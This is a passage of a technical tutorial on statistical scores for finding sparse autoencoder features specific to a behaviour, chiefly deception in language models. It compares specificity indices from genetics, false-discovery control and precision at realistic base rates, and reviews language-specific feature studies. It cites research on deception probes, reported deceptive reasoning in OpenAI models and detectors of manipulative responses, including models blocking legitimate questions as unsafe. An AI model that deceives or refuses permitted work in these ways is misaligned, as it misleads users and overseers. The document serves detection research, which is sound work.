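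Honest and deceptive answers to the same prompt need a different shuffle, one that swaps labels only within each prompt. This tests whether the feature distinguishes lies from truth in the same scenario. The shared feature, which easily passes the general test, would fail this one. No shuffle can correct a flaw in the panel itself, such as a difference in text length between conditions.

### Comparing features that fire equally often

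We can also compare a feature's specificity with that of other features that fire at a similar rate. Santus and colleagues compared genes this way and found that long non-coding genes are no more specific than protein-coding genes active in the same number of cells.

They sorted the macaque cells into four types and counted a gene as active in a cell if its normalised expression exceeded 1. For each gene $i$, their index, Upsilon, is

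$$\upsilon_i = \max_j \frac{O_{ij} - E_j}{1 - E_j}$$

where $O_{ij}$ is the share of the gene's active cells that belong to type $j$, and $E_j$ is that type's share of all cells. A gene active in the same proportion of every type scores 0, and one active in a single type scores 1.

Santus and colleagues paired each non-coding gene with a protein-coding gene active in a similar percentage of cells. In one pair, a newly discovered non-coding gene scored 0.90 and the protein-coding gene *RORA* scored 0.89. When they instead paired genes with similar Upsilon scores, the non-coding genes were active in fewer cells.

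Matching also removed a difference between non-coding and protein-coding genes in the response to Ebola infection. Of 186 non-coding genes whose activity changed, 78% changed in only one cell type. The odds of this were about twice as high as for protein-coding genes, but after matching the odds ratio was 0.90, close to 1, which would mean no difference.

This result comes more from the matching than from the index. Upsilon, like tau, gives the rare feature a perfect score of 1. On a panel with equal numbers of texts per condition, $O_{ij}$ for the top condition equals TSI, so Upsilon ranks features in the same order as tau. Santus and colleagues report that Upsilon identified known marker genes better than tau, but they chose the markers by statistically comparing cell clusters, which probably made the test partly circular.

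Upsilon also depends on the relative sizes of the conditions. If a feature fires on every text in one condition and on 10% of texts elsewhere, its Upsilon is 0.82 when that condition supplies 50% of the panel, but 0.31 when it supplies 5%. Researchers who use Upsilon should therefore keep the conditions equal in size.

Matching is easy to apply to SAEs. For each feature, the researcher finds the few hundred others with the closest number of firings and records the share with a lower tau. A perfect tau is unremarkable for a feature with three firings, because many of its matched features have one too. Matching also partly cancels out artefacts that raise the scores of all the matched features, such as longer texts in one condition. However, a real deception feature will look average if most features at its firing rate are specific to something.

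*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* uses matched features to check a causal test. For each of 405 features strongly associated with a token, it selected three controls with similar firing rates and activation strengths but different associated tokens. Removing the original feature's contribution harmed prediction of its associated token more than other predictions in 45% of cases. Removing a control's contribution had this effect on the original feature's token in only 0.5% of cases. Activity alone therefore cannot explain the effect, although more than half of the selected features failed the test.

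### Extended tau and SPECS

Two newer indices from genetics sound as if they might make these corrections unnecessary. The 2022 extension of tau, which can assign a gene to several tissues, requires a tau of at least 0.85 and includes every tissue whose expression exceeds

$$x_{\max} - z\sigma$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gene's non-zero values across tissues, and $z$ is a constant fitted to each dataset. For the leading feature, $\sigma$ is 15.6 percentage points, so refusals would count as a second condition if $z$ were about 1.3 or more.

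The rule added many tissue assignments across five human datasets. In GTEx, the 2,782 specific genes had one assigned tissue each before the rule was applied and 4,680 gene–tissue pairs in total afterward. Some additions make anatomical sense, such as assigning the digestive enzyme gene *ALPI* to the duodenum as well as the small intestine. But only 484 genes were specific in all five datasets, less than a quarter of even the shortest list of specific genes. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable because the datasets covered between 13 and 56 tissues, and a gene cannot be identified as specific to a tissue that is missing from the dataset.

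Extended tau does not correct for rarity. Its $\sigma$ measures how much a gene's expression varies between tissues, not how uncertain each value is. A feature that fired three times would therefore get the same result as one that fired three hundred times in the same proportions across behaviours. Only the expression floor protects against weakly expressed genes.

SPECS does use the individual samples. For a condition $d$, Everaert and colleagues compute

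$$p_d = \sum_{k \neq d} \pi_k\, P(Y_k < Y_d)$$

where $P(Y_k < Y_d)$ is the chance that a random sample from condition $k$ has a lower value than one from $d$, and the weights $\pi_k$ set how much each comparison counts. On 12,766 GTEx samples from 31 tissues, they called a gene specific to a tissue if its score there exceeded 0.95 and specifically absent if the score fell below 0.05.

Their tests show the effect of using individual samples. When they multiplied the counts of 50 genes by five in one tissue, SPECS ranked some of these genes lower than the other indices did, because the raised values still overlapped with those in other tissues. When they increased the variance up to 50-fold, only the SPECS scores fell. An index that responds to overlap seems better for telling individual texts apart.

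SAE features present a difficulty that these tests mostly avoided, because a feature is silent on most texts. The formula gives no credit for ties, so two silent texts count against the feature. If a feature fires on a share $r_d$ of the target texts and $r_k$ of another condition's, each comparison reduces to

$$P(Y_k < Y_d) = r_d(1 - r_k)$$

With equal weights, the leading feature scores 0.38 for deception, and no feature can exceed 0.95 unless it fires on more than 95% of lies. The rare feature scores 0.003, which keeps it off the candidate list. But that score is also below the 0.05 cut-off, so the feature would count as specifically absent from deception, the only condition in which it fires.

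Counting each tie as half, as is usual for an AUROC, changes the comparison to $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(r_d - r_k)$. The rare feature then scores 0.50, the same as chance, and the leading feature scores 0.67. But the dense feature scores 0.65, so a background check is still necessary. SPECS outperformed tau most clearly when Everaert and colleagues removed the zeros from the target tissue by adding a constant to the counts, so its advantage on SAE features is unproven.

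### Controlling false discoveries

A p-value of 0.01 is weak evidence when a researcher tests 20,000 features, because about 200 would reach it by chance. The usual correction is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the selected features. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest rank $r$ at which

$$p_{(r)} \le \frac{r}{m}\,q$$

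and keeps every feature up to that rank. With $q = 0.1$, on average no more than 10% of the selected features should be false. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of correlated ones.

Of 20,000 features that each fire three times and have no preference, about 93 will fire only on lies by chance, each with a p-value of 1 in 216, or 0.0046. The limit at rank 93 is 0.00047, so the procedure selects none of them. If 100 other features had much stronger evidence, the last of the 93 would move to rank 193, where the limit is still only 0.00097. In that case, a feature that fires only on lies would need five firings to be selected.

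This gives a principled way to choose a minimum number of firings. A feature with three firings cannot get a p-value below 0.0046 in this test, so dropping it loses no discoveries and makes $m$ smaller. If 12,000 of the 20,000 features fire too rarely to pass, removing them before testing raises the p-value limit for the rest by a factor of 2.5. The minimum must depend only on total firings, not on the labels.

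Small p-values require many shuffles. *CANNs* (2026), which describes a toolkit for analysing networks of neurons, points out that $S$ shuffles cannot produce a p-value below $1/(S+1)$. To select a single feature from 32,768 at $q = 0.1$, a researcher would need over 327,000 shuffles. If the texts are independent, features that fire the same number of times have the same null distribution, so the researcher can simulate that distribution once for each firing count and reuse it.

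Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen needed only 200 shuffles because, for each shuffle, they recorded the largest difference between conditions across all 32,000 or so features. A real difference larger than 95% of these maxima is significant even after allowing for the number of features. They used raw differences in mean activation because standardising across features inflates the maximum when shuffling the labels leaves little but noise. The method would fail with raw tau because some rare feature scores a perfect 1 in almost any shuffle, so tau first has to be converted to a rate-matched p-value.

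Enkhbayar controlled false discoveries with knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the features that keep their correlations with each other but have no link to the labels. A feature counts as a discovery only if it helps predict the label more than its copy does, by a large enough margin. The method selected 129 of the 512 features at a target false discovery rate of 10%. The guarantee on that rate depends on modelling the activations accurately, and the study used a normal distribution, which is a poor fit for features that are exactly zero on most texts. The test can also miss real effects, so the other 383 features may not all be noise, although the paper suggests they are.

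*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) sets a stricter standard, limiting the chance of even one false selection. It studies a network that predicts from DNA sequence which stretches of DNA are accessible in 12 cell types of the zebrafish embryo. On one sample, the method groups each layer's units into a tree, with strongly correlated units on nearby branches. On a second sample, it tests whether the layer as a whole carries information about differences between the cell types, then moves down to smaller groups only where the larger group passed. A group $C$ of $|C|$ units out of $M$ passes if

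$$p_C \cdot \frac{M}{|C|} \le \alpha$$

so the whole layer faces the ordinary threshold $\alpha$ and a single unit faces $\alpha/M$. Below the top of the tree, each test asks whether a group adds information beyond the rest of the layer.

The method selected 112 of 352 units, with at most a 2.5% chance of any false selection. Many of their patterns matched DNA motifs with known roles in the corresponding cell types, although the network had never been given those motifs. In simulations with known answers, the error rate stayed near the intended 5%, whereas picking the top units by average score almost always included a false one. That comparison makes the method look better than it should, because the average score didn't depend on what the network was predicting, while a ranking by tau would at least use the labels.

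The tree could be useful for split features. In the simulation with pairs of nearly redundant units, the method found almost every pair even in the smallest samples, but needed thousands of observations to identify the individual units. It might likewise show that a group of seven refusal features carries information even when no single feature passes the test. Applying it to an SAE would be demanding. A single feature among 32,768 would need a p-value of about 0.0000015, and each test must account for all the other features. So far, the method has been tried only on DNA models.

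### Confirmation on new texts

The scores of selected features are biased upwards, because some of them reached the top partly by luck. Everaert and colleagues describe a correction that shrinks noisy scores, but they used simple cut-offs for their own results. Testing the features on new texts is a more direct check. If each of the 93 lucky features again fired three times on a new panel, we would expect fewer than one to fire only on lies.

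Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, used 7,063 prompts to choose features for eleven tasks and kept another 1,755 for evaluation. They applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction within each task, which limits the expected share of false positives among the features chosen for that task. This suits a researcher who will report deception and refusal features separately.

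The new texts should come from new sources. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* split its text into blocks containing different articles. Of 600 selected features, 191 could not be tested because their tokens were too rare in the held-out block. For 118 of these, the token was the "send" in "Townsend", which occurred 140 times in the selection data, above the minimum of 60, but only in one article. A random split of passages would have put that article on both sides and made the features look confirmed. Tests of deception features should therefore hold out whole scenarios, so that a feature for one company's name is not mistaken for a feature for lying.

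Holding out texts leaves fewer for the search, which again hurts rare features most. A genuine feature that fires on 0.3% of lies would fire about three times in 1,000 new lies, and would have about a 5% chance of not firing at all. In 10,000 new lies it would fire about 30 times, enough to distinguish it from chance. A researcher with only a few dozen doubtful candidates can score them on far more texts than the original panel contained.

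## Scoring a feature for one named behaviour

Tau and the entropy score measure how concentrated a feature's activity is, but not which behaviour it is concentrated in. Keeping only the features that fire more often on deceptive answers than on any other behaviour would still leave the dense feature on the list, and would discard one that fires on 39% of lies and 40% of refusals. Geneticists looking for liver genes had the same problem and devised scores for a single named tissue.

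### Indices that name a condition

Schug and colleagues added a second term to entropy for this purpose:

$$Q_t = H - \log_2 p_t$$

Here $H$ is the feature's entropy across all conditions and $p_t$ is the target condition's share of its total activity. Both terms are zero when all the activity is in the target, so a lower Q means greater specificity. A feature equally active in all six conditions has a Q of 5.17 bits. Q has no upper limit, because the second term keeps growing as the target's share approaches zero.

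For deception, the leading feature has an entropy of 1.65 bits and a target share of 57%, which adds 0.81 bits and makes Q 2.46. The shared feature gets 1 bit from each term, so its lower Q of 2.00 ranks it as more specific to deception, even though it fires as often on honest answers as on deceptive ones. The leading feature's target-share term is 0.19 bits lower than the shared feature's, but its entropy is 0.65 bits higher. This is again because of its four low rates of 2% to 4%. If they were zero, its Q would be 1.50. Sampling error is too small to explain the ranking, since with 1,000 texts per condition it is only about 0.08 bits for the leading feature's Q.

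Schug and colleagues included the entropy term so that a gene could count as specific to a tissue even if it is more active elsewhere, as long as only a few tissues share it. In a search for deception features, this can produce a bad ranking. A feature that fires on 10% of lies and 40% of honest answers has a Q of 3.04. One that fires on 40% of lies and 16% of everything else has a Q of 4.05, so it ranks as less specific to lies, even though only this feature fires more on lies than on honest answers. Q is better suited to finding features that a few behaviours share, such as a feature for withholding information that fires on both lies and refusals.

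Q is also less stable than entropy. When Schug and colleagues resampled their replicate measurements, the standard deviation of the entropy $H$ was below 0.2 bits for 97% of genes. The standard deviation of Q was as high as 1 bit even among the 95% of gene–tissue pairs where it was lowest, probably because the logarithm of a small share varies so much. Q is likewise unstable for features that rarely fire, since one extra firing on a lie can change it by 1 bit.

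Jensen–Shannon specificity compares the feature's profile with an ideal one that has all its activity in the target. If $p$ is the list of the feature's shares and $e^t$ is the ideal profile, the score is

$$\text{JSS}_t = 1 - \sqrt{H\!\left(\frac{p+e^t}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p)}{2}}$$

It runs from 0 for no activity in the target to 1 for activity only there. Although the formula uses the whole profile, the other conditions cancel out, leaving

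$$\text{JSS}_t = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1-p_t}{2} + \frac{p_t}{2}\log_2 p_t - \frac{1+p_t}{2}\log_2\frac{1+p_t}{2}}$$

The score therefore ranks features in the same order as the target's share does, and the share is much easier to interpret. A common cut-off of 0.5 corresponds to a share of about 58%, however many conditions there are. *Systematic identification of long intergenic non-coding RNAs expressed in bovine oocytes* used this cut-off and classed 80% of the non-coding RNAs it found in cow egg cells as tissue-specific. More than 37% had a perfect score of 1. A laboratory test supported the results for four of the five RNAs it covered, but those five were the most abundant, so the test provides little evidence about perfect scores among weakly expressed RNAs.

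A third option is to divide the target's rate by the highest rate in any other condition. The shared feature scores exactly 1, which means it is useless for distinguishing lies from truth. The ratio is undefined for the rare feature because its other rates are all zero, but adding a pseudocount of 5 texts to every condition fixes this.

| Feature | Target's share | Q, in bits (lower is more specific) | Jensen–Shannon | Ratio to strongest rival | Ratio with 5 texts added |
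|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 57% | 2.46 | 0.49 | 2.0 | 1.98 |
| Rare | 100% | 0 | 1.00 | Undefined | 1.60 |
| Dense | 23% | 4.68 | 0.24 | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| Shared | 50% | 2.00 | 0.44 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

Only the last column ranks the leading feature first. However, the ratio compares the target condition only with the strongest other condition, so a feature that fired on 20% of all other texts would get the same score.

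### Differences and AUROC

Neural network researchers usually compare the target directly with a set of contrasting examples. The simplest scores use mean activation. *Mammo-SAE* (2025), which studies a model of breast X-rays, ranks features by their mean activation on images that show a finding, such as a mass. It does not subtract their activation on other images, so a feature that is always active could rank first.

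Subtracting the mean for the contrasting examples removes a constant background, but the difference still depends on each feature's scale. A feature that averages 50 on lies and 45 elsewhere would outrank one that averages 2 on lies and 0 elsewhere. Something similar happened in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), which applies an SAE to a physics model. The feature with the largest difference in mean activation was dense and unselective, so the researchers did not accept it as representing the concept.

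Firing rates avoid the problem of scale because they all run from 0 to 100%. The next table gives the difference in firing rates for two choices of contrasting text. Its last column is the class selectivity index, a score from research on image classifiers.

| Feature | Lies minus average of other conditions | Lies minus honest answers | AUROC, lies against other conditions | Class selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
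| Leading | 34 points | 36 points | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Rare | 0.3 points | 0.3 points | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Dense | 30 points | 30 points | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Shared | 32 points | 0 points | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The difference in rates ranks the rare feature last, but it barely separates the other three unless the comparison is with honest answers alone. The choice of comparison matters more here than the formula.

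Pairing the examples sharpens the contrast further. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) looks for SAE features tied to a particular language by giving a model the same content in that language and in English. It measures how much each feature's activation differs within each pair, then scores the feature with a signal-to-noise ratio, which is high when the difference is large and consistent. It repeats the comparison in plain text, bullet points and JSON, and flags features whose difference depends heavily on the format. A deception researcher could do the same with honest and deceptive answers to the same prompt.

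If a feature is recorded only as firing or not firing, AUROC just rescales the difference in firing rates. It is more useful with activation strengths because it covers every threshold. But a good AUROC does not guarantee that any particular threshold works. *Beyond Liars' Bench* tested deception probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at a fixed probability threshold of 0.5. In a test where the model hides its knowledge of a user's gender, one probe had an AUROC of 0.61 but a recall of 0.00. In another, where the model gives wrong answers to questions about hazardous subjects, a probe had a recall of 0.76 but an AUROC of only 0.31. It flagged most of the lies, but tended to score honest answers higher.

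Reporting several numbers is therefore better. The neutrino study lists each feature's AUROC, its firing rate, its lowest AUROC against matched controls, and its enrichment, which is how over-represented the target is among the strongest 1% of activations. It rejected candidates that had high enrichment but rarely fired. One accepted feature had an AUROC of 0.832 on the data used to find it and 0.840 on held-out data.

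### Class selectivity and its critics

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, borrowed the class selectivity index from neuroscience. The index, which Gale and colleagues later tested, is the difference between two mean activities divided by their sum. If the conditions are equal in size, it depends only on the top condition's share of the activity, so it ranks features in the same order as tau. Criticisms of its rankings therefore apply to tau as well.

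Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units matter more to a network by setting one unit at a time to zero and measuring how much worse the network performed. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, selectivity had almost no correlation with the damage (0.095). In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. They acknowledged that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low selectivity score, but they found similar results with mutual information, which does count that information.

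Gale and colleagues found the index misleadingly high. They describe a unit in AlexNet with a class selectivity of 0.92 for monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 were monarchs. But the dataset contained 1,241 monarchs, so a threshold that admitted only those 60 images would miss 95% of the monarchs. The unit did not activate at all for 72 of them.

Lowering the threshold lets in many images from other classes. Each unit examined had a threshold that best balanced hits against false alarms, and at least 96% of the images above it belonged to the wrong class. This was mostly because each class was rare. Monarchs made up less than 0.2% of the 721,536 images, so a unit that caught every monarch and responded to only 5% of the other images would respond to 29 wrong images for each monarch.

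*Selectivity considered harmful* gives an even simpler example, a hypothetical unit that responds only to ten images of cats. Its class selectivity is 1, the maximum. The paper contrasts this with a second measure, the largest share held by any single class among the 1,000 images that activate the unit most. Only ten images activate this unit, so the other 990 have an activation of zero. About a tenth of those will be cats, making the share (10 + 99)/1,000, or about 0.11.

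The paper calls this second measure "precision", but in the sense used here, the unit's precision is 100%, because it fires only on cats. Its recall is only 1%, because it fires on ten of the 1,000 cats in the test set. The measure detects this low recall because it counts as many images as the class contains. Gale and colleagues counted only 60 images, which is why their butterfly unit scored 0.98.

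Removing one unit may do little harm if other units carry the same information. *Selectivity considered harmful* avoids this weakness of the earlier experiments by controlling selectivity during training. Reducing selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not affect accuracy in one network, and reducing it in another improved accuracy by over 2%. Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy in every network tested.

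*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), a later reply, gives selectivity a larger role, but only early in training. It found that selective units appear during the first passes through the data, and that removing them then does more damage than removing them later. It also notes that the earlier experiments on training used only fairly small networks and datasets.

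All of this research concerns neurons in image classifiers, so its findings about accuracy may not apply to SAE features, which are trained to be sparse. The problem with the ten-cat unit also affects SAE features, because it follows from the arithmetic. The rare feature, which fires on three of 1,000 lies, is a more extreme case.

### Recall, precision and the base rate

On a panel with conditions of equal size, the target's share of a feature's firings equals the feature's precision. The leading feature fires on 700 texts, 400 of them deceptive, so its share and precision are both 57%. When deception is the top condition, tau, Jensen–Shannon specificity and class selectivity all rescale this number, and none of them measures recall. The rare feature can therefore have a perfect tau with a recall of 0.3%, so a researcher has to report recall separately.

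Precision on the panel is also a poor guide to precision in use, because a sixth of the panel's texts are deceptive and ordinary text contains far fewer lies. If a feature fires on a share $r$ of deceptive texts and a share $f$ of other texts, and a share $\pi$ of all texts are deceptive, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose 100 of 10,000 texts are deceptive and the rest are ordinary web text. The leading feature fires on 40% of the deceptive texts (40) and 2% of the ordinary ones (198). Its precision is 17%, because only 40 of the 238 texts it fires on are deceptive.

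| Share of texts that are deceptive | Precision, leading feature | Precision, dense feature |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 60% |
| 10% | 69% | 14% |
| 1% | 17% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.15% |

Recall and AUROC are the same in every row. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on fraud defences, recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates because the true rate is rarely known exactly. In its example, a defence stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 0.1% of harmless interactions. If one interaction in 1,000 is an attack, the defence's precision is only 47.4%.

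The same problem affects detectors that read a model's output. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) used GPT-4.1 to detect hidden manipulation in other models' responses. For one type, in which a model blocks legitimate questions as unsafe, GPT-4.1 had a recall of 0.99 and a precision of 0.82 when half the responses were manipulative. If only 5% of responses were manipulative, the formula gives a precision of about 0.19.

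The base rate also differs between models. According to AEI, an American think tank, OpenAI found deceptive reasoning in about 4.8% of responses from its o3 model and 2.1% from GPT-5-thinking. A feature with the leading feature's firing rates would have a precision of about 50% at o3's base rate and 30% at GPT-5-thinking's, even though it distinguished lies from other text equally well in both cases.

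Precision also depends on which texts count as ordinary. The leading feature fires on 20% of refusals, so if refusals made up 5% of the non-deceptive texts and web text made up the rest, its precision at a 1% base rate would fall from 17% to 12%. The shared feature never fired on web text, so its measured precision there is 100%, but among answers to the panel's own prompts its precision would be no better than the base rate.

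Small firing rates on ordinary text are hard to measure but strongly affect precision. To reach 50% precision at a 1% base rate, the leading feature would have to fire on 0.4% of ordinary texts instead of 2%, which is only about four firings in a sample of 1,000. The rare feature fired on none of the 1,000 web texts, but its true rate there could easily be as high as 0.3%, the same as its rate on lies. Its precision would then be 1%, not the 100% estimated from the sample.

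### When one feature misses most cases

A feature with low recall may still be useful. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) defines sensitivity as how reliably a feature fires on the texts it should. It cites absorption, where a narrower feature fires in place of a general one, as one cause of low sensitivity. A deception feature with a recall of 40% could be missing texts for this reason, and other features might catch them.

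Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, developed a way to assemble such groups for image models. They score each feature on whether it fires when a labelled attribute is present, using a measure that combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

With $\beta = 1$, precision and recall count equally. Klotz and colleagues recommend $\beta = 0.5$ for choosing features, which gives precision more weight, because other features in the group can catch examples that one feature misses. The method picks the best feature, sets aside the examples it catches, and then picks the feature that best matches the examples not yet caught. It repeats this until adding another feature no longer improves the group's $F_1$, which is computed by counting the attribute as present whenever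 any feature in the group fires.

On the invented panel, $F_{0.5}$ is 0.53 for the leading feature, 0.48 for the shared one, 0.27 for the dense one and 0.01 for the rare one. Suppose a second feature detects 30% of lies, all missed by the leading feature, and fires on 1% of ordinary texts. Together they have a recall of 70% and fire on at most 3% of ordinary texts. At a 1% base rate, their precision is at least 19%, slightly higher than the leading feature's alone.

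These groups consistently matched the labels better than single features did. But a larger dictionary is more likely to produce a match by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score that an untrained SAE with random weights got with the same method. They also edited images to change one attribute at a time. Larger dictionaries improved the match with the labels, but often made the chosen features respond less reliably to the edits.

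### Choosing a score

The right score depends on what the feature is for. A monitor needs precision at a realistic base rate, but a researcher looking for parts of a mechanism may accept a feature that also fires on refusals. The third column shows which invented feature ranks first by each score.

| Question | Score | Top feature | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the activity concentrated anywhere? | Tau or entropy score | Rare | Which condition it is in, and recall |
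| Do only a few conditions, including the target, share the activity? | Q | Rare | Whether the feature is more active elsewhere |
| How much of the activity is in the target? | Target's share or Jensen–Shannon specificity | Rare | Recall |
| Does the feature separate the target from its closest rival? | Ratio to strongest rival, with a pseudocount | Leading | All the other conditions |
| Does it separate lies from truth in the same scenario? | Difference in firing rates between paired answers | Leading | Text outside the scenario |
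| Does it tend to be more active on lies than on other texts? | AUROC | Leading | Performance at a chosen threshold, and the base rate |
| How many lies does it catch? | Recall | Dense | False alarms |
| When it fires, how likely is a lie? | Precision at a stated base rate | Rare and shared, on web text | Missed lies |
| Is it a good first member of a group? | $F_{0.5}$ | Leading | How precision changes with the base rate |

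## What happened when entropy was used to find language-specific features

The fullest test of a specificity index inside language models has used human languages as the conditions, which is convenient because a text's language is easy to identify. Researchers have used entropy to look for units specific to one language, first among neurons and then among SAE features.

### LAPE on neurons

*Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduced language activation probability entropy (LAPE) and applied it to the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers. Each neuron produces one number per token and counts as active when that number is above zero. Its firing rate in a language is the fraction of that language's tokens on which it is active. Dividing each rate by the sum of the neuron's rates over all languages gives shares, and LAPE is the Shannon entropy of those shares.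 A low value means high specificity, as it does for genes.

Tang and colleagues keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. They also require a neuron's firing rate to exceed a threshold in at least one language, and they assign the neuron to every language in which it does. The threshold is the 95th percentile of all firing rates, which is 51.5% in LLaMA-2 70B, the largest model they tested.

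Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of French tokens, 30% of Spanish tokens and 6% of tokens in each of five other languages. Its entropy is 2.08 bits, out of a maximum of 2.81. If that puts it in the lowest 1%, it counts as a French neuron but not a Spanish one. A neuron with rates a hundredth as high has the same entropy, so only the threshold removes it. Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2026) use the threshold in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* to discard "uniformly inactive neurons that achieve low entropy trivially", since a neuron's few activations can easily all fall in one language by chance.

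In LLaMA-2 70B, the method selected about 23,000 of 2.29 million neurons. Tang and colleagues switched off the neurons for one language at a time and had GPT-4 rate the model's answers from 1 to 10. Switching off the Chinese neurons lowered the score for Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46, whereas switching off random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. The method separated related languages less well. The score for Spanish answers fell from 3.51 to 2.01 without the Spanish neurons, but also to 2.29 without the French ones.

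They also computed the entropy from mean activations instead of firing rates. Switching off the neurons chosen this way harmed other languages more, which is some evidence for building a behaviour panel from firing rates.

Gurgurov and colleagues tested the selection differently, by training only the neurons selected for a language on text in that language. Across 12 languages with little training data, this improved Llama-3.1-8B more than training an equal number of random neurons did. They selected the 5% of neurons with the lowest entropy instead of 1%, so the method does not seem to depend on an exact cut-off.

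### Three filters for SAE features

Andrylie and colleagues adapted LAPE to SAE features in 2025 and called the result SAE-LAPE. Their main model was Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers. Each layer had an SAE with 131,072 features, so they searched about 2.1 million features in total. They measured firing rates in 15 languages, using 1,000 to 3,000 short texts (roughly 40,000 to 120,000 tokens) per language.

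The original activity threshold did not work on features. These SAEs keep only 32 features active per token, so the average feature fires on about 0.02% of tokens, and the 95th percentile of firing rates is just 0.07%. A feature could reach that by firing on 28 tokens out of 40,000. Andrylie and colleagues replaced the threshold with three filters:

1. The feature must fire on more than 10% of tokens in at least one language.
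2. It must fire in at least 98% of the texts in that language.
3. No other language may have a firing rate of half the highest rate or more.

The first two filters make sampling error almost irrelevant, because a feature that passes has fired thousands of times, in nearly a thousand texts or more. The third filter does the most to establish specificity. The method computes each feature's entropy but sets no cut-off for it, and the filters would allow a very high entropy. If a feature's rate in each of the other 14 languages were just under half its highest rate, its entropy-based specificity score would be only 0.01, although its tau would be 0.50. Most of the selected features nevertheless had low entropy.

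The filters left 540 language-specific features, about one in 3,900. Another 503 passed the activity filters but belonged to two or more languages. The language-specific features were mostly in the middle and late layers, while those shared by nine or more languages were in the early and middle layers.

### What the 540 features do

To check whether the features were interpretable, Andrylie and colleagues had one language model describe each feature from the examples that activated it most strongly, and another use the description to predict where else the feature would activate. The median accuracy of these predictions was about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Features with lower entropy, meaning more language-specific ones, tended to have more accurate descriptions.

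The descriptions also showed that one "Turkish" feature fired most strongly on verb endings in Romance languages, and one "Japanese" feature fired strongly on parts of Bulgarian words. Firing rates cannot reveal this because they don't measure how strongly a feature fires. A researcher with a list of deception features should therefore read each feature's strongest activations across the whole panel, not only those on lies.

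Andrylie and colleagues next measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. They suppressed all of a language's features at once by subtracting a fifth of each feature's maximum activation at every token. This mostly raised perplexity in the target language and had much less effect on the others. Suppressing neurons chosen by LAPE had weaker effects that were less confined to the target language. English was an exception, as suppressing its features changed perplexity little.

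The results were much less clear on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns. Suppressing the Japanese features in every layer cut the model's accuracy in English from 81% to 52%, close to chance, while suppressing the French features had no effect even in French. The changes were small when the first and last few layers were left out. The method of suppression probably explains some of the damage. Japanese features are mostly inactive on English text, so setting them to zero would change little, but subtracting a fixed amount pushes the model's activations away from their normal values. A similar test of deception features should set them to zero where they fire, because other methods may cause damage unrelated to what the features represent.

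Adding the features instead of subtracting them could change the language the model wrote in. Andrylie and colleagues generated 100 texts for each setting, without a prompt. Stronger steering produced the target language more often, but also more incoherent text. In some outputs that contained code, the model wrote the comments and messages in the target language and kept the programming keywords in English.

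Finally, they used the features to identify the language of new texts by counting how often each language's features fired and choosing the language with the most firings. On Llama 3.2 1B, this did slightly worse than fastText, a standard text classifier, and far better than the same method with neurons. The advantage over neurons did not carry over to the larger of two Gemma models:

| Model | SAE features | Neurons | fastText |
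|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 92.4% | 89.8% | 98.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91.7% | 92.2% | 98.3% |

Most of the errors came from a few languages. The feature-based classifier recognised only 10% of English texts on the smaller Gemma model and none on the larger one. English had few features, so its firing count could not get as high as those of other languages. In Llama, the classifier labelled a German sentence about a Russian chess player as Russian, partly because Russian had 26 features and German had 13. Anyone who combines behaviour features this way should at least divide each behaviour's firing count by its number of features.

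### Why the filters suit language better than deception

A French feature can fire throughout a French text because nearly every token is evidence of the language. But a deception feature that fires only on the two tokens in 200 where the model states the lie fails the first filter, even if it detects every lie.

The second filter requires cleaner labels than a deception panel is likely to have. If 6% of the answers labelled deceptive are really honest, a perfect deception feature fires on only 94% of them and fails the filter. Language labels contain almost no such errors.

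None of the four features on the invented panel would pass. The table applies the second and third filters to their text firing rates:

| Feature | Fires on 98% of lies | All other conditions below half the highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leading | No (40%) | No (refusals are at exactly half) |
| Rare | No (0.3%) | Yes |
| Dense | No (90%) | No |
| Shared | No (40%) | No |

The third filter is the easiest to reuse. It is equivalent to requiring the target's rate to be more than twice that of its strongest rival. A researcher could combine it with a much lower minimum text firing rate, set just high enough that features would seldom pass by chance. The original filters might still suit behaviours that run through a whole reply, such as flattery.

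The results for English show another way a strict filter can fail. English made up 74% of the text used to train the Llama SAEs, yet it had fewer language-specific features than languages that were much rarer in that text. Andrylie and colleagues suggest that each English feature covers a narrower range of text, so it does not always fire often enough to pass the filter. In the last layer, one English feature responds to conversation and storytelling and another to formal, factual writing. Deception features could be similarly narrow, with one responding to boasts and another to cover-ups, for example. Requiring each feature to fire on nearly all lies would then exclude them all.

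### Language or script

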